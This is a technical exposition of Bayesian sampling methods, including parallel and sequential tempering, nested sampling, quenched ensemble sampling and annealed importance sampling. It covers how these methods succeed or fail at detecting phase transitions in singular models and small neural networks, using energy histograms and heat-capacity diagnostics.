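Nagata and Mototake (2024), in *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable*, derive the amount of prior volume at each level of loss. Near the minimum, the volume per unit of excess loss $t$ grows as $t^{\lambda-1}$ when the multiplicity is 1. Tempering multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta t}$. The energy above the minimum, $x=nt$, then has density proportional to

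$$x^{\lambda-1}e^{-\beta x},$$

which is a Gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$ and mean $\lambda/\beta$.

Nabika and colleagues show that the average acceptance rate is twice the probability that the colder of two independent replicas has the higher energy. If the colder replica's $\beta$ is $r$ times the hotter one's, the Gamma law gives

$$\text{acceptance}=2\Pr\left(B<\frac{1}{1+r}\right),$$

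where $B$ has a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\lambda$. The sample size, the minimum loss and the temperatures themselves have all dropped out, leaving only $\lambda$ and the ratio $r$. For equal acceptance at every rung, each $\beta$ should therefore be the same multiple of the one before, which makes the ladder geometric. *Refined Gradient-Based Temperature Optimization for the Replica-Exchange Monte-Carlo Method* (2026) gives the same rule in the language of physics: a geometric ladder has even acceptance when the specific heat does not change with temperature. The specific heat here is $\beta^2$ times the variance of the energy, which equals $\lambda$.

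For the hexagon, with $\lambda=8.5$, doubling $\beta$ at each rung gives an acceptance rate of about 0.16. Multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt2$ instead raises the rate to 0.48, close to the 0.5 that Nabika and colleagues give as optimal for the alternating scheme. With $\lambda=50$, doubling $\beta$ would give an acceptance rate below 0.001.

The step in $\log\beta$ has to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Going from $\beta=1/600$ to 1 with half the swaps accepted takes about 19 steps for $\lambda=8.5$ and 47 for $\lambda=50$. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda=500$ and would need about 150. This may be part of the reason exchange helps more in singular models than in regular ones, as Nagata and Watanabe (2008) proposed in *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines*. They supported the idea by comparing free energies from the sampler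 with theoretical values.

*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* proposes using the theoretical acceptance rate to check convergence. A measured rate far from the prediction would show that something is wrong, though at high temperatures the problem may be the Gamma law, which holds only near the minimum. A measured rate that matches the prediction is weaker evidence of convergence. If all the replicas are stuck in one phase and sample it well, their energies follow that phase's own Gamma law and the acceptance rate still looks right.

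### A population that cools together

Sequential tempering, usually called sequential Monte Carlo, replaces the permanent ladder with a population of parameter settings, or particles, that moves through the temperatures once. Nabika and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Draw a large number of particles from the prior.
2. Choose the next inverse temperature, and give each particle the weight $W=\exp(-\Delta\beta\,nL_n(w))$, where $\Delta\beta$ is the increase.
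3. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that low-energy particles gain copies and high-energy ones tend to disappear.
4. Move every particle with some Markov chain steps at the new temperature, and return to step 2 until $\beta=1$.

The product of the average weights estimates the marginal likelihood, using the same identity as stepping-stone sampling. Most implementations choose $\Delta\beta$ from the Kish effective sample size of the weights, $(\sum W)^2/\sum W^2$, which equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal. A common choice is the largest step that keeps the effective sample size at half the number of particles.

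If both phases have enough particles when they separate, reweighting and resampling adjust each phase's share from then on, and particles don't have to cross between them. But a phase with only ten of 1,000 particles at the separation has a sampling error of about 30 per cent in its weight, or 0.3 nats in its log weight, and a phase with none can't reappear unless a particle crosses into it.

Resampling also creates identical copies of particles, which the Markov chain steps must move apart. Too few steps leave the population with little diversity, but adding steps means fewer particles can be run in the same computing time. Nabika and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the chains at each new temperature swap states with stored draws from the previous one, so that the updates start from distinct points. The hybrid was more accurate than sequential Monte Carlo on artificial distributions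 with several modes, and it did not require tuning the number of steps.

### A slab and a spike

Both methods rely on high-temperature sampling to find the important phases. Brewer and Donovan (2015), in *Fast Bayesian Inference for Exoplanet Discovery in Radial Velocity Data*, give a simple example of how this can fail, drawing on John Skilling's 2006 work. A broad, low "slab" of probability has a narrow, tall "spike" in the middle, like two Gaussians of different widths with the same centre. Although there is only one peak, a chain in the slab almost never finds the spike, because the spike's volume is so small, and a chain in the spike almost never leaves, because the density outside is so low.

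*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) uses a version with exact answers. The prior is a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and the likelihood is the sum of a wide Gaussian bump (the slab, width 1) and a narrow one (the spike, width 0.1). The spike's height is set so that the spike holds 90 per cent of the posterior mass. In 50 dimensions, the region where the spike dominates the likelihood contains only about $3\times10^{-26}$ of the prior mass and about $4\times10^{-19}$ of the slab's posterior mass.

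If we treat the two bumps separately, we can calculate the spike's share at each temperature for $D=50$:

| $\beta$ | Share of probability in the spike |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.15% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.975 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% |

The spike comes to dominate the posterior in the last tenth of the ladder. A population of 1,000 particles will have none in the spike at $\beta=0.5$, and by the time the spike dominates, the particles are too far away to reach it. Resampling can't fix this, because it only copies existing particles.

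Replica exchange has a similar problem. A replica that starts in the spike can move to the slab only if swaps carry it to a $\beta$ of around 0.25, where the spike spreads out and merges with its surroundings. But the spike's energy is about 88 nats below the slab's near the crossing, so swaps keep returning the replica to the cold end. In practice, the number of replicas in the spike will not change. Any that start there will occupy the coldest rungs, and if none do, the whole ladder will stay in the slab. The swap acceptance rate can still be high throughout, particularly on a finely spaced ladder.

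The polygon network also has a broad phase that fits less well and a narrower one, the hexagon, that fits better. But its chains can still cross at the temperature where the two phases have equal weight, and the hexagon never becomes as rare as the spike. At $n\beta=300$, the free-energy formula gives the hexagon about 0.6 per cent of the two phases' combined probability, or six particles in a population of 1,000. The formula is unreliable at such small sizes, but an error of a few nats would be small compared with the 38 nats that separate slab and spike at $\beta=0.5$. Whether tempering works depends on how hard it is for chains to cross at the temperature where the phases have equal weight.

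### Theorems on slow mixing

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, turned this kind of failure into a theorem. For a region $A$, they define the persistence at inverse temperature $\beta$ as

$$\gamma(A,\beta)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi(A)}\right\},$$

where $\pi_\beta(A)$ is the region's share at that temperature and $\pi(A)$ its share at $\beta=1$. The persistence is small if heating the distribution nearly empties the region.

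Suppose that the chains rarely enter or leave $A$ at the cold end, and that the persistence of $A$ is exponentially small over a range of hotter temperatures. Suppose also that no swap can jump over this range, either because it extends to the hot end or because the distributions on its two sides barely overlap. Tempering then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, for any number and choice of temperatures, because the chain can enter $A$ easily only at temperatures where $A$ holds almost no probability.

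Their main statistical example is a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians with equal weights and different widths, $\sigma_1>\sigma_2$, in $M$ dimensions. At inverse temperature $\beta$, the odds of the narrow peak against the wide one are about

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^{M(1-\beta)}.$$

If one peak is half as wide as the other and $M=100$, the odds at $\beta=0.5$ are $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$. If the widths are equal, the odds stay even at every temperature. A companion paper, *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009), proves that in this case tempering mixes in polynomial time, while plain Metropolis sampling takes exponential time. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) improves on the positive results with a bound that grows only with the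 logarithm of the required accuracy.

The three-state Potts model from physics has a real phase transition. Each of many sites has one of three colours, and states with more matching pairs have higher probability. In the mean-field version, every site interacts with every other. At the critical temperature, a disordered phase with equal numbers of each colour coexists with ordered phases in which one colour covers about two thirds of the sites. Bhatnagar and Randall (2015) prove in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models* that tempering takes exponential time at this temperature with any ladder of polynomial length. Woodard and colleagues show that low persistence explains this result, because the ordered phases already have an exponentially small share of the probability just above the critical temperature.

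The Ising model is the same system with two colours. Its ordered phases, by contrast, grow continuously out of the disordered one as the temperature falls, and tempering mixes quickly if it uses enough temperatures. But Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering fails to mix quickly if the number of temperatures stays fixed while the system grows.

Tempering can also make sampling slower. Bhatnagar and Randall found a restricted version of the Potts model on which tempering is exponentially slower than an ordinary chain at the target temperature. For the Ising model with an external field, they replaced the tempered intermediate distributions with ones that offset the effect of entropy and give polynomial mixing. The design uses detailed knowledge of the model's distribution, which is rarely available for a neural network.

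These theorems describe growth with problem size, so they don't give the running time for any particular network. They do imply that the cold chain can miss most of the posterior even when swap rates are high and the hottest chain mixes perfectly. Woodard and colleagues add that R-hat and the other standard checks will rarely detect this failure.

### Tempered sampling on the slab and spike

Yallup tested the failure directly by comparing tempered sequential Monte Carlo, with 1,000 particles, to a new method called quenched ensemble sampling. Both used the same gradient-based steps, so only the sequence of intermediate distributions differed. The table gives the error in the log marginal likelihood, with the variation over three runs, and the Kish effective sample size per million gradient evaluations.

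| Dimensions | Error, tempered (nats) | Error, quenched (nats) | Effective sample size, tempered | Effective sample size, quenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.29 ± 0.00 | −0.01 ± 0.03 | 48,393 | 6,564 |
| 50 | −2.30 ± 0.00 | +0.16 ± 0.21 | 26,233 | 3,707 |
| 200 | −2.32 ± 0.01 | +0.04 ± 0.32 | 13,168 | 2,698 |
| 500 | −2.32 ± 0.05 | +0.22 ± 0.12 | 3,957 | 702 |

The tempered error is almost exactly $\log 0.1=-2.303$, which is the error a sampler would make if it measured the slab perfectly and never reached the spike. Missing 90 per cent of the posterior lowers the estimated log marginal likelihood by only 2.3 nats, but the occupancy estimate is as wrong as it can be, because it puts the spike's share at zero instead of 90 per cent.

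All the usual diagnostics looked good. The runs agreed to within a few hundredths of a nat, and the effective sample size was five to seven times that of the correct method. This is because the Kish formula measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the existing particles, and a population confined to one smooth phase has very even weights. Yallup also tried finer temperature schedules, but the error stayed at about 2.3 nats.

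### Nested sampling

Nested sampling, which Skilling introduced in 2006, descends through energy levels instead of temperatures:

1. Draw $N$ points from the prior.
2. Remove the point with the highest energy $E$, and record it.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, restricted to energies below $E$.
4. Repeat until the remaining region can contribute almost nothing to the marginal likelihood.

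Each removal shrinks the enclosed prior volume by a factor of about $e^{-1/N}$, so the sampler knows roughly how much volume lies below each recorded energy. If $G$ is the fraction of the prior with energy below $E(G)$, the marginal likelihood is a one-dimensional integral:

$$Z(\beta)=\int_0^1 e^{-\beta E(G)}\,dG.$$

The temperature appears only in this final sum, so a single run gives results for every $\beta$. Applying an order parameter to the recorded points and adding up the weights in each phase also gives that phase's occupancy at any temperature the run has reached.

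Brewer and Donovan explain that the removal step uses only the ranking of the energies, so it makes no difference how abruptly the likelihood rises. In the 50-dimensional slab and spike with $N=1{,}000$, the sampler passes through the main part of the slab after about 7,000 removals, reaches the edge of the spike's region after about 59,000, and reaches the main part of the spike after about 93,000. At every stage, some points lie closer to the centre than others, so the removals keep moving the population inwards. Tempering does not move a population into the gap between the two phases, because at almost every temperature the tempered posterior has negligible probability there.

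The recorded curve also shows whether there is a phase transition. At inverse temperature $\beta$, the posterior weight at a given depth depends on $\log G+\beta\log L$, where $L$ is the likelihood. If the graph of $\log L$ against $\log G$ is concave throughout, this sum has a single maximum at every temperature. If part of the graph is convex, the sum has two maxima at some temperature, so two phases with different energies coexist there. Brewer and Donovan found such transitions in velocity measurements of two stars with planets, ν Ophiuchi and Gliese 581. They attribute such transitions to data that contain one large effect and a smaller one.

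Step 3 is the difficult part. A hard energy limit gives the sampler no gradient to follow until it hits the limit, so nested sampling usually relies on methods that ignore gradients. According to Yallup, nested sampling has seen little general use beyond about 100 dimensions. In Yallup's comparison, it was accurate on the slab and spike in 10 and 50 dimensions. On an ordinary Gaussian in 100 dimensions, it overestimated the log marginal likelihood by 0.66 nats, mainly because the new points had not moved far enough from their starting points.

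### Quenched ensemble sampling

Yallup replaces the hard limit with a soft one. At energy level $E$, the particles follow the distribution

$$\rho_E(w)\propto\varphi(w)\,\bigl(E-nL_n(w)\bigr)_+^{\nu},$$

where the subscript means that the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. With $\nu=0$ this is the hard limit of nested sampling. With $\nu=2$, Yallup's default, the density falls smoothly to zero at the limit, and its gradient pushes particles towards lower energy everywhere inside.

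The rest of the algorithm resembles sequential tempering. It lowers the limit $E$ until the weights reach a target effective sample size, reweights the particles and replaces those above the new limit. It then moves the whole population with Langevin steps that include an accept-or-reject test. The algorithm uses the weights to measure how much the volume shrinks, whereas nested sampling assumes an average rate of shrinkage.

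The value of $\nu$ matters because the distribution becomes the tempered posterior at $\beta$ as $\nu$ goes to infinity with $E=\nu/\beta$. On the slab and spike in 200 dimensions, the results were accurate for $\nu$ between 0.75 and 2.25. Above about 2.5 the sampler began to lose the spike, and at $\nu=4$ its error was −2.24 nats, nearly the same as for tempering. Very small values also gave worse results, with an error of −0.78 nats at $\nu=0.5$ and 3.6 times as many gradient evaluations as at $\nu=4$. The default is therefore close to the edge of the accurate range, at least on this problem.

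Quenched sampling also needs more computation than tempering. On a plain Gaussian, where tempering has no difficulty, the number of evaluations grew with dimension as $D^{0.86}$ for tempering, $D^{1.21}$ for quenched sampling and $D^{1.75}$ for nested sampling. (Nested sampling uses likelihood evaluations instead of gradients, so only the growth rates are comparable.) In 10,000 dimensions, quenched sampling passed through 14,493 levels and tempering through 502. Small errors also accumulated over the longer path. Quenched sampling underestimated the log marginal likelihood by 0.89 nats on average, compared with 0.12 for tempering. Longer runs at each level did not clearly help, but doubling the number of particles reduced the average error to 0.62 nats.

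The user must also decide when the sampler should stop. Both nested and quenched sampling normally stop when the remaining volume, multiplied by the best likelihood found so far, would add little to the total. In the slab and spike, this condition holds as soon as the particles leave the slab, before any of them has reached the spike. Yallup therefore used a far stricter stopping rule and tightened it in proportion to the dimension. An analyst who doesn't suspect a second phase would have no reason to use the stricter rule.

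A harder test used a model from physics, a field on a 40 by 40 grid with 1,600 variables. At the chosen setting, an ordered and a disordered phase have equal probability, and a barrier of about 741 nats separates them. Tempered sampling with 8,000 particles never found the ordered phase, even with 10,000 equally spaced temperatures, close to the 11,502 levels in the quenched runs. Quenched sampling found both phases and gave the ordered one a share of 54.3 per cent, varying by 0.9 points between runs.

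This is strong evidence that quenched sampling can reach a phase that tempering misses, but weaker evidence that the share is accurate, since Yallup used earlier quenched runs to find the setting at which the two phases are equally probable. The free energies provide a partial check. Tempering gave a log marginal likelihood of −54.54 and quenched sampling gave −53.76. The gap of 0.78 nats is consistent with the two methods agreeing on the disordered phase and tempering missing the remaining 54.3 per cent of the total.

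### Which method suits which obstacle

Tempering is the better choice when phases of similar width lie on opposite sides of a barrier. Yallup compared the two population methods on a posterior with two equal peaks, where the correct share for each peak is 0.5. In 50 dimensions, the tempered runs gave 0.49 ± 0.04 and the quenched runs gave 0.60 ± 0.19. In 200 dimensions, both were noisy: the tempered runs gave 0.52 ± 0.20 and the quenched runs gave 0.63 ± 0.25.

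The noise builds up during the long descent because, once the peaks have separated, each replacement can shift the balance between them by chance and nothing corrects these shifts. In 100 dimensions, four of ten quenched runs with resampling at every level lost one peak. The default, which resamples less often, kept both peaks in all ten runs. In ordinary nested sampling, we can estimate the effect from the number of replacements. With 1,000 live points and 50 nats of shrinkage after the separation, an even split between the peaks drifts with a standard deviation of about 0.16, or 0.6 nats in the log-odds. Reducing this to the 0.18 nats needed to locate the polygon crossing within 10 data points would take about 12,000 live points.

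If a sampler loses one of two symmetric peaks, its estimate of the marginal likelihood $Z$ does not change, so an accurate $Z$ does not guarantee accurate occupancies. An analyst who needs precise odds could use a quenched run to find the phases, then compute each phase's free energy by thermodynamic integration.

Quenched and nested sampling do better when a narrow phase lies at the bottom of a slope that starts in the broad phase, as it does in the slab and spike. They need particles on that slope all the way down. If the narrow phase is somewhere else and its slope covers only a billionth of the region at a given energy, a population of 1,000 particles will almost certainly have none on that slope and will descend into the wrong basin. Woodard and colleagues suspect that sampling from distributions with very narrow peaks in unknown places is NP-complete, in which case no general method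 would solve it efficiently.

An analyst who already knows of a candidate phase, perhaps from training runs, can check a tempering ladder for poor mixing by running it twice, once with every replica started in phase A and once with every replica started in phase B. If the two runs settle on different occupancies at $\beta=1$, the ladder has not mixed, whatever its swap rates. Agreement is good evidence that the ladder mixes between A and B, but it doesn't rule out a third phase that neither run has visited.

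All these methods are difficult to apply to large networks, because swaps, particle weights and energy limits depend on the total energy over the whole dataset. An estimate from a small batch can be wrong by many nats, enough to reverse a swap decision or put a particle on the wrong side of a limit. Yallup sampled networks with at most 1,280 parameters, using the full dataset at every step. When comparing two activation functions on five small classification tasks, tempered and quenched sampling agreed to within 0.6 nats. Yallup's separate scan found no sign of a transition in these networks.

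## Energy fluctuations as signs of a transition

Choosing an order parameter requires some knowledge of the solutions, which analysts of large networks usually lack, but the energy $E=nL_n(w)$ can be computed for any model. When two phases coexist, the variance of the energy often rises and its histogram may have two peaks. Neither sign is enough to establish a transition, and both can be absent when one occurs.

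### The covariance identity

Let $f(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss or the number of hull vertices. Its average under the tempered posterior is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]=\frac{\int f(w)\,e^{-\beta E(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-\beta E(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ brings a factor of $-E$ into each integral, and the quotient rule then gives

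$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]=-\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\beta[fE]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[E]\bigr)=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(f,\ell),$$

where $\ell=-E$ is the log-likelihood. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, builds a general framework on this identity, which holds for regular and singular models alike. Draws at one temperature therefore predict how an average will change at nearby temperatures.

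If $f$ is the indicator of phase B, the identity gives the rate at which B's occupancy changes. With only two phases, and with $\bar E_A$ and $\bar E_B$ for their average energies,

$$\frac{d\pi_B}{d\beta}=\pi_A\pi_B(\bar E_A-\bar E_B),\qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\log\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}=\bar E_A-\bar E_B.$$

At the polygon network's predicted crossing, 601 data points, the average energies of the pentagon and hexagon differ by about 10.85 nats. One more data point has roughly the same effect as raising $\beta$ by $1/601$, so the log-odds between them change by 0.018 nats per data point. The free-energy formula gave the same rate.

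Physicists use two measures of fluctuation, the susceptibility of a quantity $f$ and the heat capacity:

$$\chi_f(\beta)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(f),\qquad C(\beta)=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(E).$$

The heat capacity is the rate at which the average energy rises with the temperature $1/\beta$. Within a single phase it is about $\lambda$. Plummer omits the factor $\beta^2$, which makes no difference at $\beta=1$ but matters when comparing temperatures.

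### The variance when two phases coexist

Suppose phase A holds a share $p$ of the posterior and phase B the rest. The variance of the energy then has a part from within the phases and a part from the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(E)=p\,V_A+(1-p)\,V_B+p(1-p)(\Delta E)^2.$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances within each phase and $\Delta E$ is the difference between their average energies. *Plaquette Ising models, degeneracy and scaling* (Johnston, Mueller and Janke, 2016) uses a simpler version without the first two terms. The last term is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals $(\Delta E)^2/4$.

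For the pentagon and hexagon at the crossing, the variances within the phases are about 7 and 8.5, so the first two terms add up to about 8. The gap adds $10.85^2/4$, or about 29. Coexistence therefore makes the variance almost five times as large as in either phase alone. The table shows both versions of the heat capacity through the transition, calculated from the free-energy formula with 601 data points and only these two phases.

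| $\beta$ | Hexagon's share | $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ | $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 44 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 18 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 17% | 26 | 18 |
| 1 | 50% | 37 | 37 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 17 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 4 | 10 |

The energy variance is higher at $\beta=0.4$, where almost all the probability is in one phase, than at the crossing, so an analyst who looked for its maximum would pick the wrong temperature. Multiplying the variance by $\beta^2$ makes the background nearly flat and the peak easy to see.

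The peak is better for detecting a transition than for locating it. If the hexagon's share were 40 per cent instead of 50, the gap's contribution would fall by only 4 per cent. A chain that crosses 15 or 20 times can therefore show that the phases coexist. Locating the critical sample size requires accurate log-odds, from either many more crossings or thermodynamic integration.

In a larger model the peak can be so narrow that a temperature sweep misses it. At the crossing the local free energies are equal, so the gap in average energy is

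$$\Delta E=\Delta\lambda(\log n_{cr}-1)+\Delta c.$$

With $\Delta\lambda=50$, $\Delta c=0$ and $n_{cr}=460$, the energy gap between the phases is about 257 nats and adds more than 16,000 to the variance. But occupancy then switches from 10 to 90 per cent over a change in $\beta$ of less than 2 per cent. On a ladder with 10 per cent steps, every rung would probably lie in one phase or the other and have an ordinary variance. The average energy would still drop by more than 250 nats between two adjacent rungs, so the analyst should plot the average energy as well as the heat capacity.

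### Two peaks in the energy histogram

A single phase can also produce a large variance, so the next step is to plot a histogram of the energies. Near an abrupt transition, the histogram has one peak for each phase, with a valley between them. In physics, this two-peaked shape is the signature of a first-order transition, in which the average energy of a very large system jumps. Janke's *First-Order Phase Transitions* shows simulations of a magnetic model whose energy stays near one value for a long time and then flips to another.

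For the polygons at the crossing, the energies within each phase have a standard deviation of slightly under 3 nats, so the peaks are nearly four standard deviations apart. If the energies in each phase follow the Gamma law, the density at the bottom of the valley is about a fifth of that at the lower peak, which makes the valley 1.6 nats deep. A few thousand independent draws would show the valley clearly.

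In a smooth crossover, the histogram keeps a single peak, which moves or changes width as $\beta$ rises. Suppose a model has 40 independent parameters, each contributing a loss of $w^4+\varepsilon w^2$ with a small positive $\varepsilon$. The effective learning coefficient is 10 at small $n\beta$, where the $w^4$ terms dominate, and 20 at large $n\beta$, where the $\varepsilon w^2$ terms dominate. The heat capacity rises gradually from 10 to 20 around $n\beta=1/\varepsilon^2$, but the chain never has a second phase to visit.

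A single peak is weak evidence against coexistence, because two phases can have similar energies. Two Gaussian peaks of equal weight and width merge into one unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At $n=600$ the average energies of the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon differ by about 2.7 nats, less than one standard deviation. Even with equal occupancies, their energies would form one peak, and the gap would add less than 2 to an energy variance of about 8.

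The valley is also a poor measure of how hard it is to move between phases. Two mirror-image solutions have identical energy distributions, so their combined histogram has no valley, no matter how high the barrier between them is.

### Does the valley deepen with size?

Two peaks do not prove that a transition is first-order either. *Three-dimensional ferromagnetic CP(N-1) models* (2019) gives the example of two-dimensional Potts models with three and four states, whose energy histograms have two peaks although the transition is known to be continuous. Jooyoung Lee and J. M. Kosterlitz proposed a stronger test in 1990. They adjusted the temperature until the peaks had equal height and measured the barrier

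$$\Delta F=\log\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the height of the peaks and $P_{\min}$ the lowest point between them. As *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* explains, a barrier that grows with the size of the system indicates a first-order transition, while one that stays the same indicates a continuous transition.

The barrier grows with the size of a lattice because a half-converted state contains both phases, and the boundaries between them add free energy. In a cube of side $L$, this added free energy is proportional to the area of the boundaries, $L^2$. Johnston and colleagues measured the boundary free energy in a three-dimensional magnetic model with a strong first-order transition. Their estimate for very large systems implies a valley roughly 24 nats deep at $L=10$ and 96 nats deep at $L=20$. Janke adds that the time between flips grows exponentially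 with size, so ordinary simulations fail in the systems where the test would be most convincing.

Small systems can also make a first-order transition look continuous. *Spin Glass and Antiferromagnetic Behaviour in a Diluted fcc Antiferromagnet* notes that when such a transition is close to becoming continuous, two separate peaks appear only in large systems.

The test needs a family of models that grow, for example by adding inputs and hidden units, with the same two kinds of solution at every size. Raising the sample size $n$ in a fixed network is not enough, because it multiplies the energy, just as raising $\beta$ does. With 6,010 data points, the pentagon and hexagon would have equal weight at $\beta=0.1$ instead of 1, but the histogram of $\beta E$ would look the same apart from chance variation in the data, with a valley still about 1.6 nats deep. If $\Delta\lambda$ and $\lambda$ both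 grow in proportion to the size of the model, the gap between the peaks grows faster than their widths, which are proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$, and the valley deepens.

The number of equivalent copies of each phase may also change along such a family. In the model that Johnston and colleagues studied, the ordered phase has $2^{3L}$ copies. The logarithm of this number enters the log-odds between the phases, so the transition temperature approaches its limit as $1/L^2$ instead of the usual $1/L^3$. Wider networks have more equivalent rearrangements of their hidden units, so the crossing may similarly drift with width.

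Equal height differs slightly from equal occupancy (equal weight), because the wider of two peaks with the same weight is lower. According to *First-order phase transitions in the three-dimensional Blume-Capel ferromagnet* (2026), equal weight generally locates the transition more accurately, while equal height is the natural choice for measuring the barrier. In the polygon network, the two conditions place the transition only six or seven data points apart.

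### Susceptibility in three singular models

Plummer looked for transitions in three singular models: a Gaussian mixture, a regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix, and a network with ten hidden units. For each model, Plummer ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at inverse temperatures spanning several orders of magnitude, then plotted the average and susceptibility of an order parameter. The susceptibility peaked in all three.

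The mixture has two components of equal weight, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the order parameter is $|\mu|$. Swapping $\mu$ and $-\mu$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so if the prior also treats them alike, each sign has exactly half the posterior probability at every $\beta$. Plummer describes the posterior as exploring both modes at low $\beta$ and concentrating on one of them at high $\beta$, but this symmetry rules out the concentration. A chain may well stay near one mode when $\beta$ is large, but then it has failed to mix.

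Plummer also attributes the susceptibility peak to fluctuations between the symmetric configurations. But $|\mu|$ has the same value in both, so moving between them adds nothing to its variance, and the peak must come from variation in how far $\mu$ is from zero. The posterior can still change shape meaningfully, from one hump around zero to two humps on either side, and $|\mu|$ is a sensible measure of this change. The sign of $\mu$ is useful only for testing the sampler, because we know that half the draws should be positive.

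In the regression, the order parameter is the second-largest singular value of the coefficient matrix, which is zero when the matrix has rank one. It shrank towards zero as $\beta$ rose, and its susceptibility peaked along the way. This could be a smooth crossover, because a susceptibility can peak without any transition. Take a single parameter $\theta$ with a standard Gaussian prior, and $n$ observations of it with unit noise that happen to average zero. The tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance $1/(1+n\beta)$, so the susceptibility of $\theta^2$ is

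$$\chi_{\theta^2}(\beta)=\frac{2\beta}{(1+n\beta)^2}.$$

It peaks at $\beta=1/n$, where the data start to outweigh the prior, although the posterior is a single Gaussian at every temperature.

For the network, Plummer measured the size of each hidden unit by $s_j=|a_j||w_j|$, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights, and defined the effective number of units as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

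$N_{\text{eff}}$ equals 1 if only one unit is active and 10 if all ten have the same size. It fell as $\beta$ rose. Plummer interprets the susceptibility peak as coexistence between configurations with different numbers of active units. A histogram of $N_{\text{eff}}$ near the peak would test this interpretation, but Plummer reports only averages and variances.

$N_{\text{eff}}$ also breaks Plummer's own rule that an observable should depend only on the model's predictions. Replacing one unit with two identical units, each with half its outgoing weight, leaves the predictions unchanged but can raise $N_{\text{eff}}$ from 1 to 2. This may help an analyst who wants to distinguish internal arrangements that give the same predictions, but a peak then need not mean that the network's predictions have changed.

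Plummer calls the experiments illustrative and does not report sample sizes, the number of chains or convergence checks. The experiments show that susceptibility is easy to compute and responds to changes in structure, but not that any of the three models has two coexisting phases.

### A scan of five small networks

Yallup applied the histogram test to networks on five standard classification tasks: wine quality, heart disease, credit approval, sonar signals and glass type. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units and between 528 and 1,280 parameters. Yallup obtained the energy distribution at $\beta=1$ by quenched ensemble sampling, with a stricter stopping rule so that each run continued to energies well below typical.

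None of the five distributions had a second peak. The slab-and-spike posterior, used as a positive control, had two clear peaks at similar dimensions, and the valley between them deepened in proportion to the dimension. The method can therefore detect a strong first-order transition in a space of this size.

However, the method's resolution is limited because it records the energy limit, which equals a particle's energy plus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.7 nats. This blurs features narrower than a few nats. For the pentagon and hexagon at their crossing, it would reduce the depth of the valley from 1.6 to about 0.9 nats. A transition like the polygon network's would still be visible in principle but could be hard to distinguish from noise.

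The absence of a second peak is evidence against two well-separated energy levels with appreciable weight at the sample sizes used. Phases with similar energies, such as two internal algorithms that fit the data equally well, could still exist without a second peak appearing, as could a phase whose basin contained no particles during the descent. Each task also had only one dataset and one network size, so the scan could not measure how a barrier grows. Yallup leaves open whether such transitions occur in finite networks on real data.

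### Annealed importance sampling

Annealed importance sampling resembles sequential Monte Carlo without resampling. It runs many independent chains from a simple starting distribution to the target, and each chain accumulates a weight along the way. Weighted averages over the final states estimate order parameters, and the average weight estimates the normalising constant.

Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm*, used it to locate transitions in magnetic models. They computed the Binder cumulant of the magnetisation $m$,

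$$U_4=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

which is 0 if $m$ has a Gaussian distribution around zero and 2/3 if it takes only two opposite values. At a continuous transition, the curves of $U_4$ against temperature for different system sizes cross at nearly the same point. For the two-dimensional Ising model, they found a crossing at $2.267\pm0.001$, compared with the exact value of 2.269. They also came close to the accepted temperatures for the three-dimensional model and two spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions.

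The starting distribution mattered much more in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks of on–off units that assign a probability to every pattern of activity. Prat Pou and colleagues compared a uniform start, in which every pattern is equally likely, with an informed start, which used the weights to estimate each unit's average activity. In a small network with random weights, the exact calculation showed a transition at an inverse temperature of about 0.6. The transition also appeared with the informed start and with replica exchange, but chains with the uniform start remained in the disordered phase. In a network with 500 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, the transition appeared at about 0.8 with the informed start and replica exchange, and at about 1.2 with the uniform start. The sampler can therefore show a convincing transition at the wrong temperature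 because its chains stay too long in the phase where they began.

The normalising constant helps to choose between two such runs. With a fixed schedule, the estimate of $Z$ is correct on average, so it exceeds the true value by $k$ nats or more with probability at most $e^{-k}$. Large underestimates are much more common because they occur whenever the chains miss an important region. If the estimates from two runs differ by many nats, the higher one is usually closer to the true value. This held in every case where Prat Pou and colleagues could compute the exact answer.

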